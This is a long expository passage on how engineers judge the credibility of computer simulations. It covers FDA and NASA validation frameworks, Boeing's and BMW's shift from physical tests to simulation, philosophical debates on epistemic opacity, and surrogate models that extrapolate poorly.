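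The V&V 40 approach starts with the context of use, meaning the job the model has to do. A company might use a blood pump simulation to decide which of two designs to build and test first, where a mistake would waste a prototype. If the company used the same simulation to replace a test with real blood, a mistake could harm patients, so this use needs far stronger evidence.

The FDA based its own guidance on this approach. The draft had nine steps and drew heavily on V&V 40, according to *Computational modeling and simulation* (Mezher, 2022). Lenz (2022), in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, quotes the agency's complaint that companies' submissions "often lack a clear rationale" for why their models are credible. The final version, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*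 (FDA, 2023), recommends the framework for models based on physics or known mechanisms but does not cover standalone machine-learning models.

In a new worked example, ASME (2026) applies V&V 40 to the metal tray of a knee implant. The simulation identifies which tray size a fatigue test would strain most, so that the laboratory can test that size. It still does the physical test, but if the simulation identifies the wrong size, a weaker one could go untested.

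Sandia National Laboratories, which uses simulation in its work on nuclear weapons, developed a scoring scheme instead. Oberkampf, Pilch and Trucano (2007), in *Predictive Capability Maturity Model for Computational Modeling and Simulation*, divided simulation work into six elements: geometry, physics, checks on the program, checks on the numerical solution, validation and uncertainty. A team rates each element on four levels of maturity. A high rating means the team has been thorough, not that its predictions are accurate enough for the job. In a presentation, Pilch (2006) had argued that people need a particular application in mind to discuss whether the evidence is sufficient. He suggested more rigour when a decision depends more on the simulation and less risk is acceptable.

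### NASA's rules after Columbia

NASA wrote its standard, NASA-STD-7009, in response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and its seven astronauts in 2003. A block of insulating foam had struck the wing during launch. The accident investigation board reported that, during the flight, engineers assessed possible damage with a formula fitted to impacts by far smaller pieces. The formula predicted that the foam could completely penetrate a heat-protection tile, but the engineers discounted this because they believed the formula overestimated damage.

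NASA issued an interim version of its standard for models and simulations in 2006 and the first full version in 2008. The 2024 edition has 43 requirements. A project first places each simulation in a grid according to how much the simulation influences a decision and how bad a wrong decision could be. If the simulation is the only information available and a failure could kill someone, NASA's guidance calls for the project to meet the whole standard. If the same failure is possible but ample flight data exist, managers and a NASA technical authority decide how much of the standard to apply.

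The team then rates the model on five factors and its results on six, scoring each factor from 0 to 4.

| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | All outputs agree with data from the real system over its full range, in its real environment |
| 3 | The key outputs agree with data from the real system in a representative environment |
| 2 | The key outputs agree with data from a sufficiently similar system |
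| 1 | The concept suits the problem and agrees with whatever comparison is available |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence |

NASA advises against combining the ratings. A wing simulation with excellent verification and a wrong turbulence model might score 4 for verification and 1 for validation, and an average of 2.5 would hide the problem.

A rule meant to prevent mistakes like Columbia's requires teams to put a warning on results from outside the range in which they have validated the model. The warning must state how far outside the range they used the model and how that could affect the results. Under this rule, the Columbia engineers would have had to state how much larger the foam was than the test pieces, but they could not have learned from it in which direction the formula would err at that size.

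In February 2026, NASA approved a revised handbook for applying the standard. NASA (2026) adds guidance on artificial intelligence and on surrogate models, which are fast statistical models trained on simulation or test results and used in place of the full simulation. The formula that researchers fitted to the 64 canister simulations was a simple surrogate. NASA warns that a surrogate has all the assumptions of the original simulation as well as limitations of its own. It says that teams using machine-learning models should show that the training data include abnormal conditions and should look for coincidental patterns. NASA concedes that this may be difficult or impossible when a supplier doesn't publish the training data.

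ASME is developing standards for artificial intelligence and machine learning, according to Machine Design. The newest industry documents focus more on the people who receive simulation results. *Simulation Credibility Assessment* (2025), by the industry project group SmartSE, proposes a qualitative credibility level to help simulation engineers and decision-makers understand each other.

### What procedure leaves to the engineer

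Procedure can replace some judgment. An engineer with little experience can run three meshes and calculate the index, and a short program can do the arithmetic. Such a study would probably have exposed the error in the Sleipner design, but only if the team had applied it to the shear in those walls. The calculated overall movement often settles on a coarse mesh, so checking only that could have been falsely reassuring.

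People at NASA still have to make the harder decisions, such as whether one system is "sufficiently similar" to another and whether agreement is good enough to count as favourable. The standard sets no level that a model must reach, but it requires projects to record their own thresholds. Teams can meet the rule on reporting uncertainty by stating that they have no estimate. Under an earlier edition, NASA told its software engineers that several requirements beginning "Shall document" didn't oblige anyone to carry out the activity itself. The 2024 edition does require teams to verify and validate their models, but not to have a technical review.

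In *Development of a fourth generation predictive capability maturity model*, Hills, Witkowski and colleagues at Sandia describe their scheme as an "expert elicitation tool", meaning an orderly way of collecting experts' opinions, so its ratings can be no better than the judgment of the experts who give them.

Writing down these decisions still helps, because a colleague can then challenge a threshold or a claim of similarity. NASA recommends that reports to decision-makers include dissenting technical opinions. Under such a rule, senior managers might have learned of the General Electric technician's doubts about the compressors, although they could still have ignored them.

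It is harder to say whether the frameworks make predictions more accurate. NASA tried its standard on four projects, including a model of the Orion capsule landing in water, and the teams favoured a structured process and consistent terms. NASA also cites a study in which surgical checklists were associated with fewer deaths and complications. Neither result shows that simulation teams make more accurate predictions when they follow a framework. Researchers could test this with a blind round robin in which a randomly chosen half of the teams had to follow a framework.

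The frameworks also rely on capable people to apply them. NASA recommends training analysts to recognise unrealistic results, but does not include training among the 43 requirements. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the use of groundwater models and found no shortage of guidance documents for modellers. The basic problems it listed included limitations in the programs, gaps in the science, and a lack of training and experience among the people who choose and use the models.

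## What is lost and gained when simulation replaces physical tests

Engineers used to get much of their experience from physical tests. Some months after designing a wing or a door pillar, they saw it in a wind tunnel or a crash hall and found out whether it behaved as expected. A simulation can also surprise engineers, because nobody can foresee everything that follows from a set of equations, loads and boundary conditions. But it can't show an effect that the model leaves out, whereas a physical test can, as happened when one left burnt oil in General Electric's compressors.

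### Seventy-seven wings, then eleven

The best-known figures come from Boeing. Garrett (2006, *Testimony of Michael Garrett*) told a US Senate subcommittee that the company tested 77 wings in wind tunnels to settle the shape of the 767 in 1980, and 11 for the 787 about 25 years later. His chart lists 38, 18 and 11 for programmes in between. The 787's wings took fewer people and less time to design, and the tunnel results matched the CFD predictions. Boeing hoped eventually to test only two or three wings per aircraft.

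The figure for the 767 is uncertain. Boeing (2003) quoted a senior manager who put it at "more than 50", and Boeing (2004) mentioned as many as 60 designs in the past. Garrett was arguing for supercomputers, so he had a reason to prefer the higher number. Even if the true figure was 50, the 787 needed about a fifth as many.

*Contributions of CFD to the 787* (Ball, 2008) shows that the number of CFD runs rose about sixtyfold while the number of wings tested fell by a factor of seven, so Boeing did roughly 420 times as many CFD runs for each wing it tested.

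Engineers gained a lot from simulation. They simulated many versions of the chevrons, the saw-toothed edges that make the 787's engines quieter, and picked the best one before testing any in an acoustic tunnel. For a military transport that had to use very short runways, they computed how blowing or sucking air at the wing's surface could keep the flow attached and increase lift. Tests of a model in a NASA wind tunnel then confirmed the idea. Garrett said that nobody could have designed that wing without CFD, which may be true, since there are far too many possible arrangements to build them all.

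A wind-tunnel test is also an idealization of flight. A model at one twentieth of full size, in the same air at the same speed, has one twentieth of the Reynolds number, so the thin layer of slow air on its surface behaves differently from the layer on the real wing. Garrett's chart of CFD's uses on the 787 includes correcting wind-tunnel results. Engineers who replace a tunnel test with a simulation are sometimes exchanging one idealization for another, and they rely on the flight test for the final check.

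Garrett expected to still need wind tunnels and flight tests, because CFD handled some flight conditions poorly. The 787's structural engineers also relied on physical tests. Mark Jenks, the vice president in charge of developing the aircraft, told Smithsonian Magazine that federal certification rests on "analysis supported by test". Engineers push the wing upwards, measure how far it bends and compare that with the computed figure. They also loaded a full-scale wing box, the beam that carries the wing's load to the fuselage, until it broke.

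Boeing had modelled the structure of the 787 in great detail, but a load test on a full-size airframe still showed that the joint between wing and body needed reinforcement. Boeing postponed the first flight in June 2009, and the aircraft flew that December. The flaw would have been far more dangerous if engineers had discovered it in service.

### The wings that nobody tests

The agreement between CFD and the wind tunnel is good evidence, but it covers only wings that had done well in CFD. According to Boeing, only designs that showed real promise on the computer went further. Tunnel tests therefore reveal when the program has overrated a wing, but engineers drop the wings it underrates and never learn of the mistake. A program could match every test for years while leading its users to reject a whole family of good wings.

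When engineers tested 77 wings rather than 11, they presumably included more that were based only on a hunch. Some of those must have done better than expected, and the engineers would have learned from them. Boeing kept part of this benefit by starting the 787's high-speed tests with four distinctly different wings. It could keep more by reserving one of the 11 places for a wing that CFD had ranked low. But that wing would probably do badly, and its designers would learn only that CFD was right, so a manager with a budget to defend would find the test hard to justify.

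### Ninety-one simulated crashes and two real ones

Car makers had stronger reasons than aircraft makers to avoid testing, because a crash test destroys the car. Alexander (2009), in *Value Proposition Development of Early Stage Computational Fluid Dynamics Analysis*, describes the process before the early 1990s. Engineers had to wait for structural prototypes, perhaps until halfway through development. They crashed them in front of high-speed cameras, studied the film, and always found problems in a new design. They then proposed changes and had to build and crash new prototypes to test the changes.

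A crash program replaces the prototype with a mesh of small elements and advances through the collision in short time steps. At each step it calculates the forces from the stretching and bending of the elements, the accelerations from the forces, and the new positions from the accelerations. A step has to be shorter than the time sound takes to cross the smallest element, or the calculation becomes unstable. Sound travels through steel at about 5,000 metres per second, so a 5 mm element allows a step of about a millionth of a second, and a crash lasting a tenth of a second takes about 100,000 steps. Halving the element size in a sheet-metal body gives four times as many elements and twice as many steps, so the calculation takes about eight times as long.

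Thomke (2001) argued in *Enlightened experimentation* that new technologies let companies run complex experiments quickly and cheaply. His best-known case is BMW's work on side impacts in the 1990s, in which a small team ran 91 simulated crashes and two real ones and improved the design's crash protection by about 30%. In earlier crash tests, the pillar between the front and rear doors had folded near its base. An engineer insisted on simulating the obvious remedy, reinforcing the base, and found that it made the car less safe because the pillar folded higher up, closer to the occupants' chests, so the team weakened the base instead.

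This is the strongest example in favour of simulation, because it improved the engineers' judgment as well as the car. The simulation showed them why their intuition was wrong, and they learned a better rule about where a pillar should fold. With physical prototypes, they would probably have reinforced the base, seen a worse result among many other changes, and had trouble finding the cause. Alexander makes the related point that simulation lets engineers look at parts that fail where no camera can see them.

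But the team knew about the fold because pillars had folded in physical crashes, and crashes of two real cars confirmed the solution.

The same pillar also shows what a simulation can leave out. According to Dassault Systèmes (2020), which sells BMW its crash software, earlier simulations accurately showed how the whole vehicle behaved in a collision, but not the local damage to sheet metal and spot welds that could decide a side-impact test. A spot weld is about as wide as one 5 mm element, so the program needs a separate rule for when the weld tears. Without that rule, welds in the model hold at any load, and an engineer who studied only such simulations would wrongly learn that real welds do too.

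### Five phases and a later first crash

Spethmann, Thomke and Herstatt (2006), in *The impact of crash simulation on productivity and problem-solving in automotive R&D*, interviewed 29 experts from the major German car makers and American universities. They divided 35 years of crash simulation into five phases, each of which changed either productivity, meaning how fast and cheaply engineers did existing work, or engineers' ability to solve problems. The distinction is useful because a company can save money on prototypes without learning anything, whereas the team that weakened the pillar had learned something. The interviews recorded how experts saw the change and did not test what engineers could do.

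Simulation replaced so many crash tests for reasons besides accuracy. Alexander thinks it spread quickly because crash tests were very expensive, no company could sell an unsafe car, and engineers' safety changes hardly affected the car's outward shape. Airflow simulation spread more slowly in car design because its results interfered with the stylists' work. Alexander had a stake in this comparison, having worked for more than 12 years at a company that sold airflow software. If he is right, companies choose which tests to drop partly for convenience, and not only according to where simulation is most trustworthy.

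By 2009 some companies were crashing prototypes almost only for late checks and the tests that governments require. BMW went particularly far. According to a post on iMechanica, a website for mechanics researchers, BMW's engineers now get their first physical feedback only after the company has made the tools for series production, when changes are extremely expensive. Before then they have no test results to calibrate their models with, so the company had to ask its software suppliers for programs that predict well without calibration.

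When simulation replaces physical tests, engineers find the problems their model covers months earlier, but they find the rest later, when fixing them costs the most. Whether a company saves money depends on how many problems turn up late, which the company can't know beforehand.

Other manufacturers also moved toward simulation, at different speeds. *20 Years of Crash Simulation at Opel* describes combining virtual and physical development. The title of ESI Group's *VW to eliminate prototypes from crash testing* states Volkswagen's aim, but ESI sells crash software, and the article describes work still in progress on how metals and plastics rupture.

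The Volkswagen article also makes a good argument against relying on prototypes. Crashes are partly chaotic, so two nearly identical cars can deform differently, and a single test shows only one outcome. Suppose that small variations in sheet thickness and weld position make a design fail in one crash out of ten. One physical test will miss the fault 90% of the time. Fifty simulations with randomly varied thicknesses and weld positions have a 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%, chance of revealing it. But this works only if the engineers vary the factors that cause the failure.

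### A racing car without a wind tunnel

Virgin Racing entered Formula One in 2010 with a car that its technical director, Nick Wirth, had developed entirely by computational fluid dynamics. Wirth argued that computing was now good enough to replace the wind tunnel, which would save a small team a great deal of money. The team finished last in 2010 and 2011 without scoring a point. In mid-2011 it parted with Wirth and made an agreement with McLaren that gave it access to a wind tunnel. It scored its first points in 2014, when it was racing as Marussia.

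Virgin's car is weak evidence that CFD cannot replace a wind tunnel, though people often cite it as proof. Virgin had little money and no previous cars to build on. The two other teams that joined in 2010 did not score a point in those seasons either, and Marussia still raced near the back of the field after it had a wind tunnel. The car's most embarrassing fault was a fuel tank too small for it to finish some races at full speed, which no wind tunnel would have revealed. Hanson's quick checks might catch a gross error like this, since an engineer can multiply the fuel burned per lap by the number of laps.

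By contrast, Team New Zealand, which won the America's Cup sailing race in 1995, combined simulation with tests on real boats. Lienhard's *The Future of Design* (1995) takes the story from an advertisement by Silicon Graphics, which supplied the computers. Experts at Carnegie Mellon University spent five years developing computer tests for boats, but the tests could still only come close to real performance. The team therefore put its computers on the dock in San Diego, a few steps from a workshop. Analysts simulated about 200 designs a night. The next day the workshop altered one of two real boats, and the crew sailed it against the unaltered one. The team simulated 10,000 designs in all and won 39 of its 40 races in the competition.

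The daily race showed how much of the simulated gain in speed was real, which further simulation could not do. If 200 hulls are equally fast but each simulated speed has an independent random error of 1%, the best-looking hull will appear about 2.7% faster than the average. This false gain grows as more designs are tried. In practice it is smaller, because similar hulls share many of the same errors. Sailing two boats together also meant that wind and waves affected both alike.

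Simulating 10,000 designs at 200 a night takes 50 nights, which leaves room for about 50 days of sailing. One real comparison for every 200 simulated designs was evidently enough, but the team made these comparisons throughout the design work. BMW ran more real tests per simulation, with two real crashes for 91 simulated ones, but ran them at the end of the project.

Lienhard thought the yacht's real design work had happened in the workshop, by trial and error, and that the computer had only extended the designers' thinking. He said engineers should be willing to do things wrong the first time, because people get something right at once only if they have already done it a hundred times. He was also "terribly afraid" that computer displays were weakening people's ability to picture objects in their minds, as Ferguson had feared. The yacht is a poor example of this danger, since its designers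 had lush computer images and still won, though they also had a real boat to look at every morning.

### Simulations that count as tests

For a long time, engineers used simulation only to prepare for official tests. In 2008, Ball described aircraft approval as "certification by demonstration", hoped for certification by simulation, and asked when and how it could be achieved. Car makers have now partly achieved it.

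Norris (2016) reports that by 2000 BMW was developing crash simulations accurate enough to replace physical tests. One of its managers insisted on a system that automatically recorded how people had produced each result, so that they could be confident of having used the correct data files. This guards against gross errors that are easier to make in simulation than in a physical test, such as using last month's version of the car.

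BMW Group's *Hybrid homologation of the future* (February 2026) announced that the company was the first car maker in Germany to replace some of the physical crash tests required for approval with simulations. The country's motor transport authority accepted the simulations as equivalent after TÜV SÜD, a technical inspection company, audited the method. A complex simulation takes around 30 hours on roughly 300 processors. BMW ran about 90,000 simulations for the latest 7 Series. It does not name the tests it replaced or say how closely the simulations matched real crashes.

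Frank Bauer, who runs BMW's virtual safety work, says that simulation has gone from a rough tool for comparing designs to a reliable source of absolute figures. Absolute figures are harder to get right than comparisons, as the FDA's pump study found with blood damage. An engineer choosing between two pillars needs only the comparison, but an authority that limits how far a dummy's chest may be compressed needs the absolute figure.

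Euro NCAP, which gives new cars in Europe their safety star ratings, has also issued guidelines for virtual tests. *Facilitating Virtual Testing at an Industrial Level by Simulation Data Management* (2026) says that manufacturers who follow them can save substantially on physical crash tests, but must make their simulations transparent and traceable and validate their models. The paper calls this a major challenge because the models need precise detail and a lot of data.

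Virtual tests could make cars safer by covering crashes that would be too expensive to test physically. A physical test uses one speed, one angle and one size of dummy, and engineers can design a car to do well in exactly that crash. An authority could ask for simulations at many speeds and with many body sizes. But the auditors who approve the car would then have to judge whether to trust a model, which is harder than reading the measurements from a crashed dummy. This supports the relocation claim, since auditors would also need engineering judgment.

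BMW says it spent about twenty years validating its methods against physical tests. With fewer tests each year, that stock of comparisons grows more slowly, while the cars keep changing. A model that predicted steel bodies well for years may not predict one with a new alloy, a new adhesive or a heavy battery under the floor. Validation standards leave the engineer to decide whether the new car is similar enough to the old ones.

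### Where gut feeling comes from

In his slides, Ball asked, with more simulation and less testing, "where does 'gut feel' come from?" He was a chief engineer at a company that was proud of having replaced tests, so his worry can't be dismissed as nostalgia. He then warned people who justify a design with the words "The computer code said" that the code had better be right.

Engineers may now get their gut feeling from simulations, as those who learned where a pillar should fold did. They can see far more crashes than their predecessors did. A poster on car development, *Data Science and Management in Virtual Product Development*, estimates that manufacturers typically run more than 10,000 crash simulations a week. But people can't look at many of them. Spending ten minutes on each of the 7 Series simulations would take 15,000 hours, or almost nine years of full-time work. Engineers learn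 from the results they study closely, and there may be fewer of those than the total suggests.

Engineers who work with simulations also learn to expect what the model shows. Someone who has seen thousands of simulated crashes in which no weld tears will not be suspicious when the next one shows the same thing. Such an engineer could catch an error that departs from the usual pattern, such as a door that passes through a seat or a load typed ten times too small, but would be much less likely to catch an error that every model shares. An engineer who has also walked around wrecked cars can notice when a simulation differs from what happens in real crashes.

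This is the most plausible mechanism for erosion in the dispute, but none of the companies has published evidence that it happens. They could find out cheaply. Before each remaining physical test, engineers would write down what they expect to see and where they think the simulation will be wrong. If those who have watched many real crashes locate the simulation's errors better than those who have watched few, then engineers were learning something from physical tests that they do not learn from simulations. The sooner a company starts, the better, because the comparison needs both engineers who have watched many real crashes and physical tests that are still taking place.

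## Trusting a computation that no one can follow

Ball's warning that the code had better be right is hard to act on when engineers have no test to compare its results with. They then need some other reason to believe the code, and they can't get one by checking each step. Silman could reread every line of his moment distribution, but a simulated crash with a million elements in the car's mesh and 100,000 time steps requires a hundred billion element updates. A person who checked one per second without sleeping would need more than 3,000 years.

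Philosophers of science have proposed several reasons to trust a computation that no one can follow. Most of these reasons concern simulations in general, but an engineer looking for gross errors has a narrower problem. A program that gives good answers nearly every time will occasionally give a bad one, and someone has to notice it.

### What effort can and cannot make visible

This difficulty is usually called epistemic opacity. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that matter to trusting its result. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys thinks most simulations are essentially opaque to humans, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person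 or group to reproduce or understand.

People can remove the ordinary kind of opacity with effort. A user who doesn't know that a design program skips the torsion check can read the manual, and a company that keeps its source code secret could publish it.

How opaque a simulation is depends on which parts of the computation an engineer needs to know. Durán and Formanek (2018) point out in *Grounds for trust* that someone who understands the circuit that adds two digits can accept its results without inspecting each addition. Similarly, an engineer who understands the formula for one element of a mesh doesn't have to check it a hundred billion times. A neural network lacks this advantage because its learned numbers have no textbook formula behind them. But nobody can foresee from the formula for one element how all the elements will act together, or whether a few distorted ones will spoil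 the result. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* accordingly treats opacity as a matter of degree.

According to Durán and Formanek, Julian Newman blames opacity on poor software engineering. He thinks people can find and correct the errors in a program built from well-organised modules. Durán and Formanek reply that modules work by hiding details from their users, so good software engineering also creates some opacity.

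Engineers can check the result of an essentially opaque computation even though they cannot follow its steps. A one-line calculation, for example, would have shown that the shear computed for Sleipner's walls was wrong.

### Whether the problem is new

Humphreys argues that computers have displaced people from the centre of producing knowledge and that philosophy of science needs new ideas to deal with this. Frigg and Reiss, in *The Philosophy of Simulation*, reply that simulation raises few if any new philosophical problems. Scientists have always studied one thing to learn about another, such as mice to learn about people.

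Frigg and Reiss's main example is a pendulum with a hinge in its arm. If the hinge is locked, a student can solve the equation of motion on paper. If it is free, the equation has to be solved numerically. But the symbols stand for the same angle, position and momentum in both cases, so they see no change in how the equation relates to the world. Whether the computer's solution is close enough to the exact one is a mathematical question, and whether the equation describes the real pendulum is a question people ask about any model.

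Humphreys answers that this argument covers what the symbols mean but not how people get from the equation to a prediction. He says that if a mathematician found an exact solution for the hinged pendulum, the opacity would disappear, so the relation between model and application would change after all. He also dismisses Frigg and Reiss's imaginary computer that calculates everything instantly. A weather forecast is useless if the program finishes after the weather it predicts, so what people can compute in practice matters as much as what they could compute in principle.

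The two sides disagree partly about what counts as "philosophical" and "new", and Humphreys admits that he has no general criterion for "philosophical". Frigg and Reiss concede a point that is more useful to engineers. When a model that people can solve exactly disagrees with a measurement, the assumptions must be wrong, unless there is a mistake in the algebra. When a simulation disagrees with a measurement, the fault may be in the assumptions, the calculation or both. When it agrees, two errors may have cancelled, as they did on the coarsest mesh for the wing.

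Frigg and Reiss want people to keep verification separate from validation. Engineers can use mesh-refinement estimates for part of verification, but the philosopher Eric Winsberg doubts that they can keep verification and validation apart in practice.

### Techniques that earn their credit

According to Frigg and Reiss, Winsberg argues that people who simulate complex physical systems begin with a sound theory, but to make it computable they add approximations and sometimes assumptions that contradict it. The theory alone therefore can't justify the result, and the modellers can't prove that the calculation is close to the exact solution. Instead, they test the model and the calculation together by benchmarking, comparing the output with measurements or with special cases that have known answers.

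Techniques that pass such tests gradually earn trust. In a 2003 passage that Durán and Formanek quote, Winsberg wrote that such techniques "carry with them their own history of prior (un)successes and accomplishments". For example, engineers trust the k-epsilon turbulence model in pipes and ducts because it has worked there, but distrust it for stalled wings, where it has not.

An engineer who knows this history can notice a familiar kind of failure, but a new kind of problem has no history, and the engineer has to recognise that it is new. Engineers can even ignore a warning because of a history, as those who discounted their formula's prediction about Columbia did.

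Durán and Formanek call their theory of this kind of trust computational reliabilism. They borrow from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that produces mostly true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes a good cup tomorrow more likely, whereas a lucky cup from a bad machine does not. On this view, researchers can be justified in believing a reliable simulation without following its steps.

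Unlike Goldman, Durán and Formanek also expect researchers to give reasons for thinking the process reliable. They name four sources of such reasons:

- verification and validation;
- robustness analysis, which checks whether models with different structures agree;
- the history of successes and failures;
- expert knowledge.

They consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic, though they give it more weight in climate science, where data for validation are scarce. They also admit that the theory has a gap, because each source has to be reliable too and they can't say where that chain of justification ends.

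Their example of robustness analysis is a pair of simulated influenza epidemics in Italy. One model represented individual people and their contacts, and the other represented whole local populations connected by travel. The epidemics peaked at almost the same time, but 5 to 10% more of the population fell ill in the second model. The modellers traced the difference to the second model's assumption that people in an area mix evenly. An engineer can use such a disagreement as a warning. But both models started from the same initial conditions, so comparing them could not have exposed a mistake in those conditions.

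### When the solver is nearly always right

A reliable process justifies belief in its rare wrong results as much as in its right ones, so computational reliabilism doesn't help a user decide which results to doubt. It may even give the user a reason to ignore a good check. Suppose an engineer compares every result with a rough estimate. This check raises an alarm for 90% of the wrong results, but also for 5% of the right ones, because rough estimates are sometimes far off. The figures are invented, and the table shows what happens over 1,000 results as the solver improves.

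| Solver is right | Wrong results | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 100 | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 99% of the time | 10 | 9 | about 50 | 15% |
| 99.9% of the time | 1 | about 1 | about 50 | 2% |

With the best solver, an engineer who always believes the computer when it disagrees with the estimate will be right 49 times out of 50, but the exception may be a gross error. It is therefore sensible to investigate each disagreement, even though the solver is probably right, because a collapse is much worse than the work of checking some fifty false alarms. However, an engineer who has investigated for years without finding anything will be tempted to stop.

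The engineer can also use checks that every correct result passes. For example, the reactions must equal the load, and a working pump must raise the pressure. A result that fails such a check is wrong, however good the solver is, so engineers have no good excuse for ignoring these checks. The checks still miss many errors, such as the wrong end conditions in the beam example.

The solver's reliability also doesn't guarantee that people typed in the right numbers. Durán and Formanek include checks on input data in verification, but an engineer who thinks only about whether the program is reliable could easily forget them.

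### Learning a model by changing it

Johannes Lenhard, another philosopher of simulation, has argued that people can learn how an opaque model behaves by manipulating it. They change an input, run the model again and see what happens, until they can anticipate the result without knowing how the computer reached it.

A student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did this in the 1980s. In 1983 MIT had begun Project Athena, which put computers into undergraduate teaching. *Project Athena at MIT* (Turkle and Schon, 1988) reports a study of its effects in four departments between April 1986 and autumn 1987. The team interviewed faculty and students, using both set and open questions. Wim Overmeer did the fieldwork in civil engineering, where students used GROWLTIGER, a finite element program in which they could draw a frame, load it and see how it bent.

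A student, called William in the study, removed a column from a complicated frame and found that the forces throughout the structure fell. He didn't believe it, so he put the column back and reduced its stiffness in small steps, which led to the same result. He worked out that the frame was nearly balanced without the column, and that the column upset this balance and bent the members around it. His approximate hand calculation still didn't match the program's results, and he found that this was because it ignored how forces redistribute as the members bend. He then changed the loads and found that under some of them the frame would collapse without the column, so he kept it.

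William was suitably suspicious of an opaque program without needing to read its code. But two of his three matching results came from that program, so a fault in the solver could have affected both. The hand calculation was the only independent check, and he had corrected it. The correction was justified because he had found a physical effect that the calculation left out. If he had only adjusted it until the numbers agreed, it would no longer have been a check.

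Few users are likely to be as curious as William, who wrote more programs than any other student interviewed. The students the study classes as "Avoiders" liked GROWLTIGER mainly because it gave them the answers. By manipulating the model, even an enthusiast learns only how it behaves, and so will probably miss an error present in every run, like the spot welds that could not tear in the crash models.

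### Professors, architects and a weapons designer

Sherry Turkle, a sociologist and psychologist at MIT, returned to the subject twenty years later in *Simulation and Its Discontents*, which opens with *What Does Simulation Want?* (Turkle, 2009). She compares the Athena interviews with what scientists, engineers and designers told her in the 2000s, many of them at MIT workshops in 2003 and 2005.

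In the 1980s, professors in every department had a "sacred space" they wanted to protect from the computer, such as drawing for architects and the lecture hall for chemists. Some civil engineers accepted computers as research tools but wanted to keep software out of structural analysis, because they feared it would keep engineers from noticing important sources of error. Law & Liberty's *Revaluing the Real* sorts the professors' complaints in Turkle's book into lost hand skills, closed code and more rigid roles. By the 2000s, people no longer thought they had a choice about using simulation. Older scientists tended to be uneasy about programs they couldn't open, and younger ones tended to accept them, but Turkle found exceptions in both groups. Some older scientists argued that reading the code proves little, since other layers of software lie beneath it.

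The strongest case for open code comes from a weapons designer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, whom Turkle calls Adam Luft. The United States stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1992, so designers have had to rely on simulation since. Luft is confident only when he can get at the code. If something goes wrong in a simulation, he wants to "dig in" and test parts of the program against each other, and he is wary of changing a weapon without writing the code himself.

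Open code helps Luft find the cause of a failure, but it helps him less in noticing one, and he concedes that nobody can check every differential equation in such a program. He runs additional simulations to find out whether the code is behaving reasonably, much as William did. He also simulates weapons that the laboratory once tested, compares the simulations with the test results, and uses the differences to judge how other simulations will be wrong. His trust therefore rests partly on a history of the kind Winsberg describes, and the test ban stopped new tests from adding to it.

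Code can also become more opaque with time. The MIT Press Reader's *Virtual Nuclear Weapons Design and the Blur of Reality*, which Turkle adapted from the book, describes how Seymour Sack, a senior designer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, was approaching retirement in 2005. His colleagues worried because he had never written down a great deal of what he remembered about the programs, so he and other designers who were about to leave were videotaped. This is a good reason to define opacity relative to a person and a time, as Humphreys does, because a program that Sack understood could be opaque to his successors even if no one had changed the code.

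The case also weakens an objection in Physics World's *The value of simulation* (2010), a critical review of the book. The reviewer argues that scientists don't need to understand every tool they use, because the knowledge remains available to the scientific community. This is often true, but some of what Sack knew was available only from him.

The review is more persuasive in its criticism of Turkle's evidence. She relies on anonymous comments and concentrates on people's reservations without indicating how common they are. Turkle says openly that she focuses on discontents because they reveal what people care about. Her cases can therefore show how users miss or catch a failure, but not how often they do.

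An architect she calls Howard Ramsen missed an error he had made when entering information for a large project. He used to check every dimension in a building he had drawn by hand, but stopped when a computer produced the drawings to hundredths of an inch, because he thought checking would be "presumptuous". His contractor, who had always checked hand-drawn plans, didn't check these either and poured the foundation. They discovered the mistake only when the framing began. Reading the program's code would not have helped them, because the error was in the input. They could have found it by adding up dimensions, but both had stopped doing so for the same reason, so the project lost the protection of having two people check.

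Diane Griffin, Turkle's pseudonym for the head of a laboratory that works out protein structures, distrusts programs she can't see inside. She complained that students who use them don't even open a converted data file to check whether it is full of zeros. Engineers she was working with had written a program to find a protein's lowest-energy shape, and they were proud of the result. Griffin saw from what she knew about proteins, not from the engineers' code, that no such protein could exist.

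Any correct result would have passed her check, so the program's general reliability did not answer her objection. By her account, the only one Turkle gives, she brought the engineers books and explained what real proteins look like, but they kept their result and she gave up.

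## Software that builds and runs the simulation itself

Griffin's engineers had at least written their own program and decided what it should look for. The claim that judgment has moved to framing the problem and setting up the model depends on people still doing that work. Software now does part of it. Surrogate models estimate a simulation's results without running it, and agents based on language models choose the mesh and boundary conditions, run the solver and write up the result.

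### Learning from finished simulations

The formula researchers fitted to the 64 canister simulations was a surrogate with seven inputs. Newer surrogates for car aerodynamics are neural networks that take the shape of the whole body as input. *CarBench* (Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven of them on a public collection of more than 8,000 simulated cars.

A network of this kind contains millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which usually start at random values. During training, it receives a car's shape as a cloud of points and calculates the pressure at each one. The training program compares these pressures with the CFD results for the same car and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the difference. It goes through all the training cars many times. The researchers keep some cars out of the training and usually stop when the error on those cars no longer falls.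 Once trained, the most accurate networks in CarBench needed about 30 milliseconds per car, while a CFD run can take hours.

Training makes the network match its examples, but it doesn't constrain what the network predicts far from them. The hinged beam with a load of 20 kN/m is a simple illustration. Suppose an engineer calculates its sag for spans of 8, 9 and 10 m, gets 11.9, 19.0 and 28.9 mm, and fits a quadratic curve through the three points. At 8.5 m the curve is within 0.3% of the correct sag. At 20 m it gives 283 mm, while the correct figure is 463 mm, because sag grows with the fourth power of the span. For a 9 m beam with fixed ends, the curve overstates the sag fivefold, because all three examples had hinged ends. By checking whether a beam's span falls between 8 and 10 m, the engineer could catch the first error but not the second.

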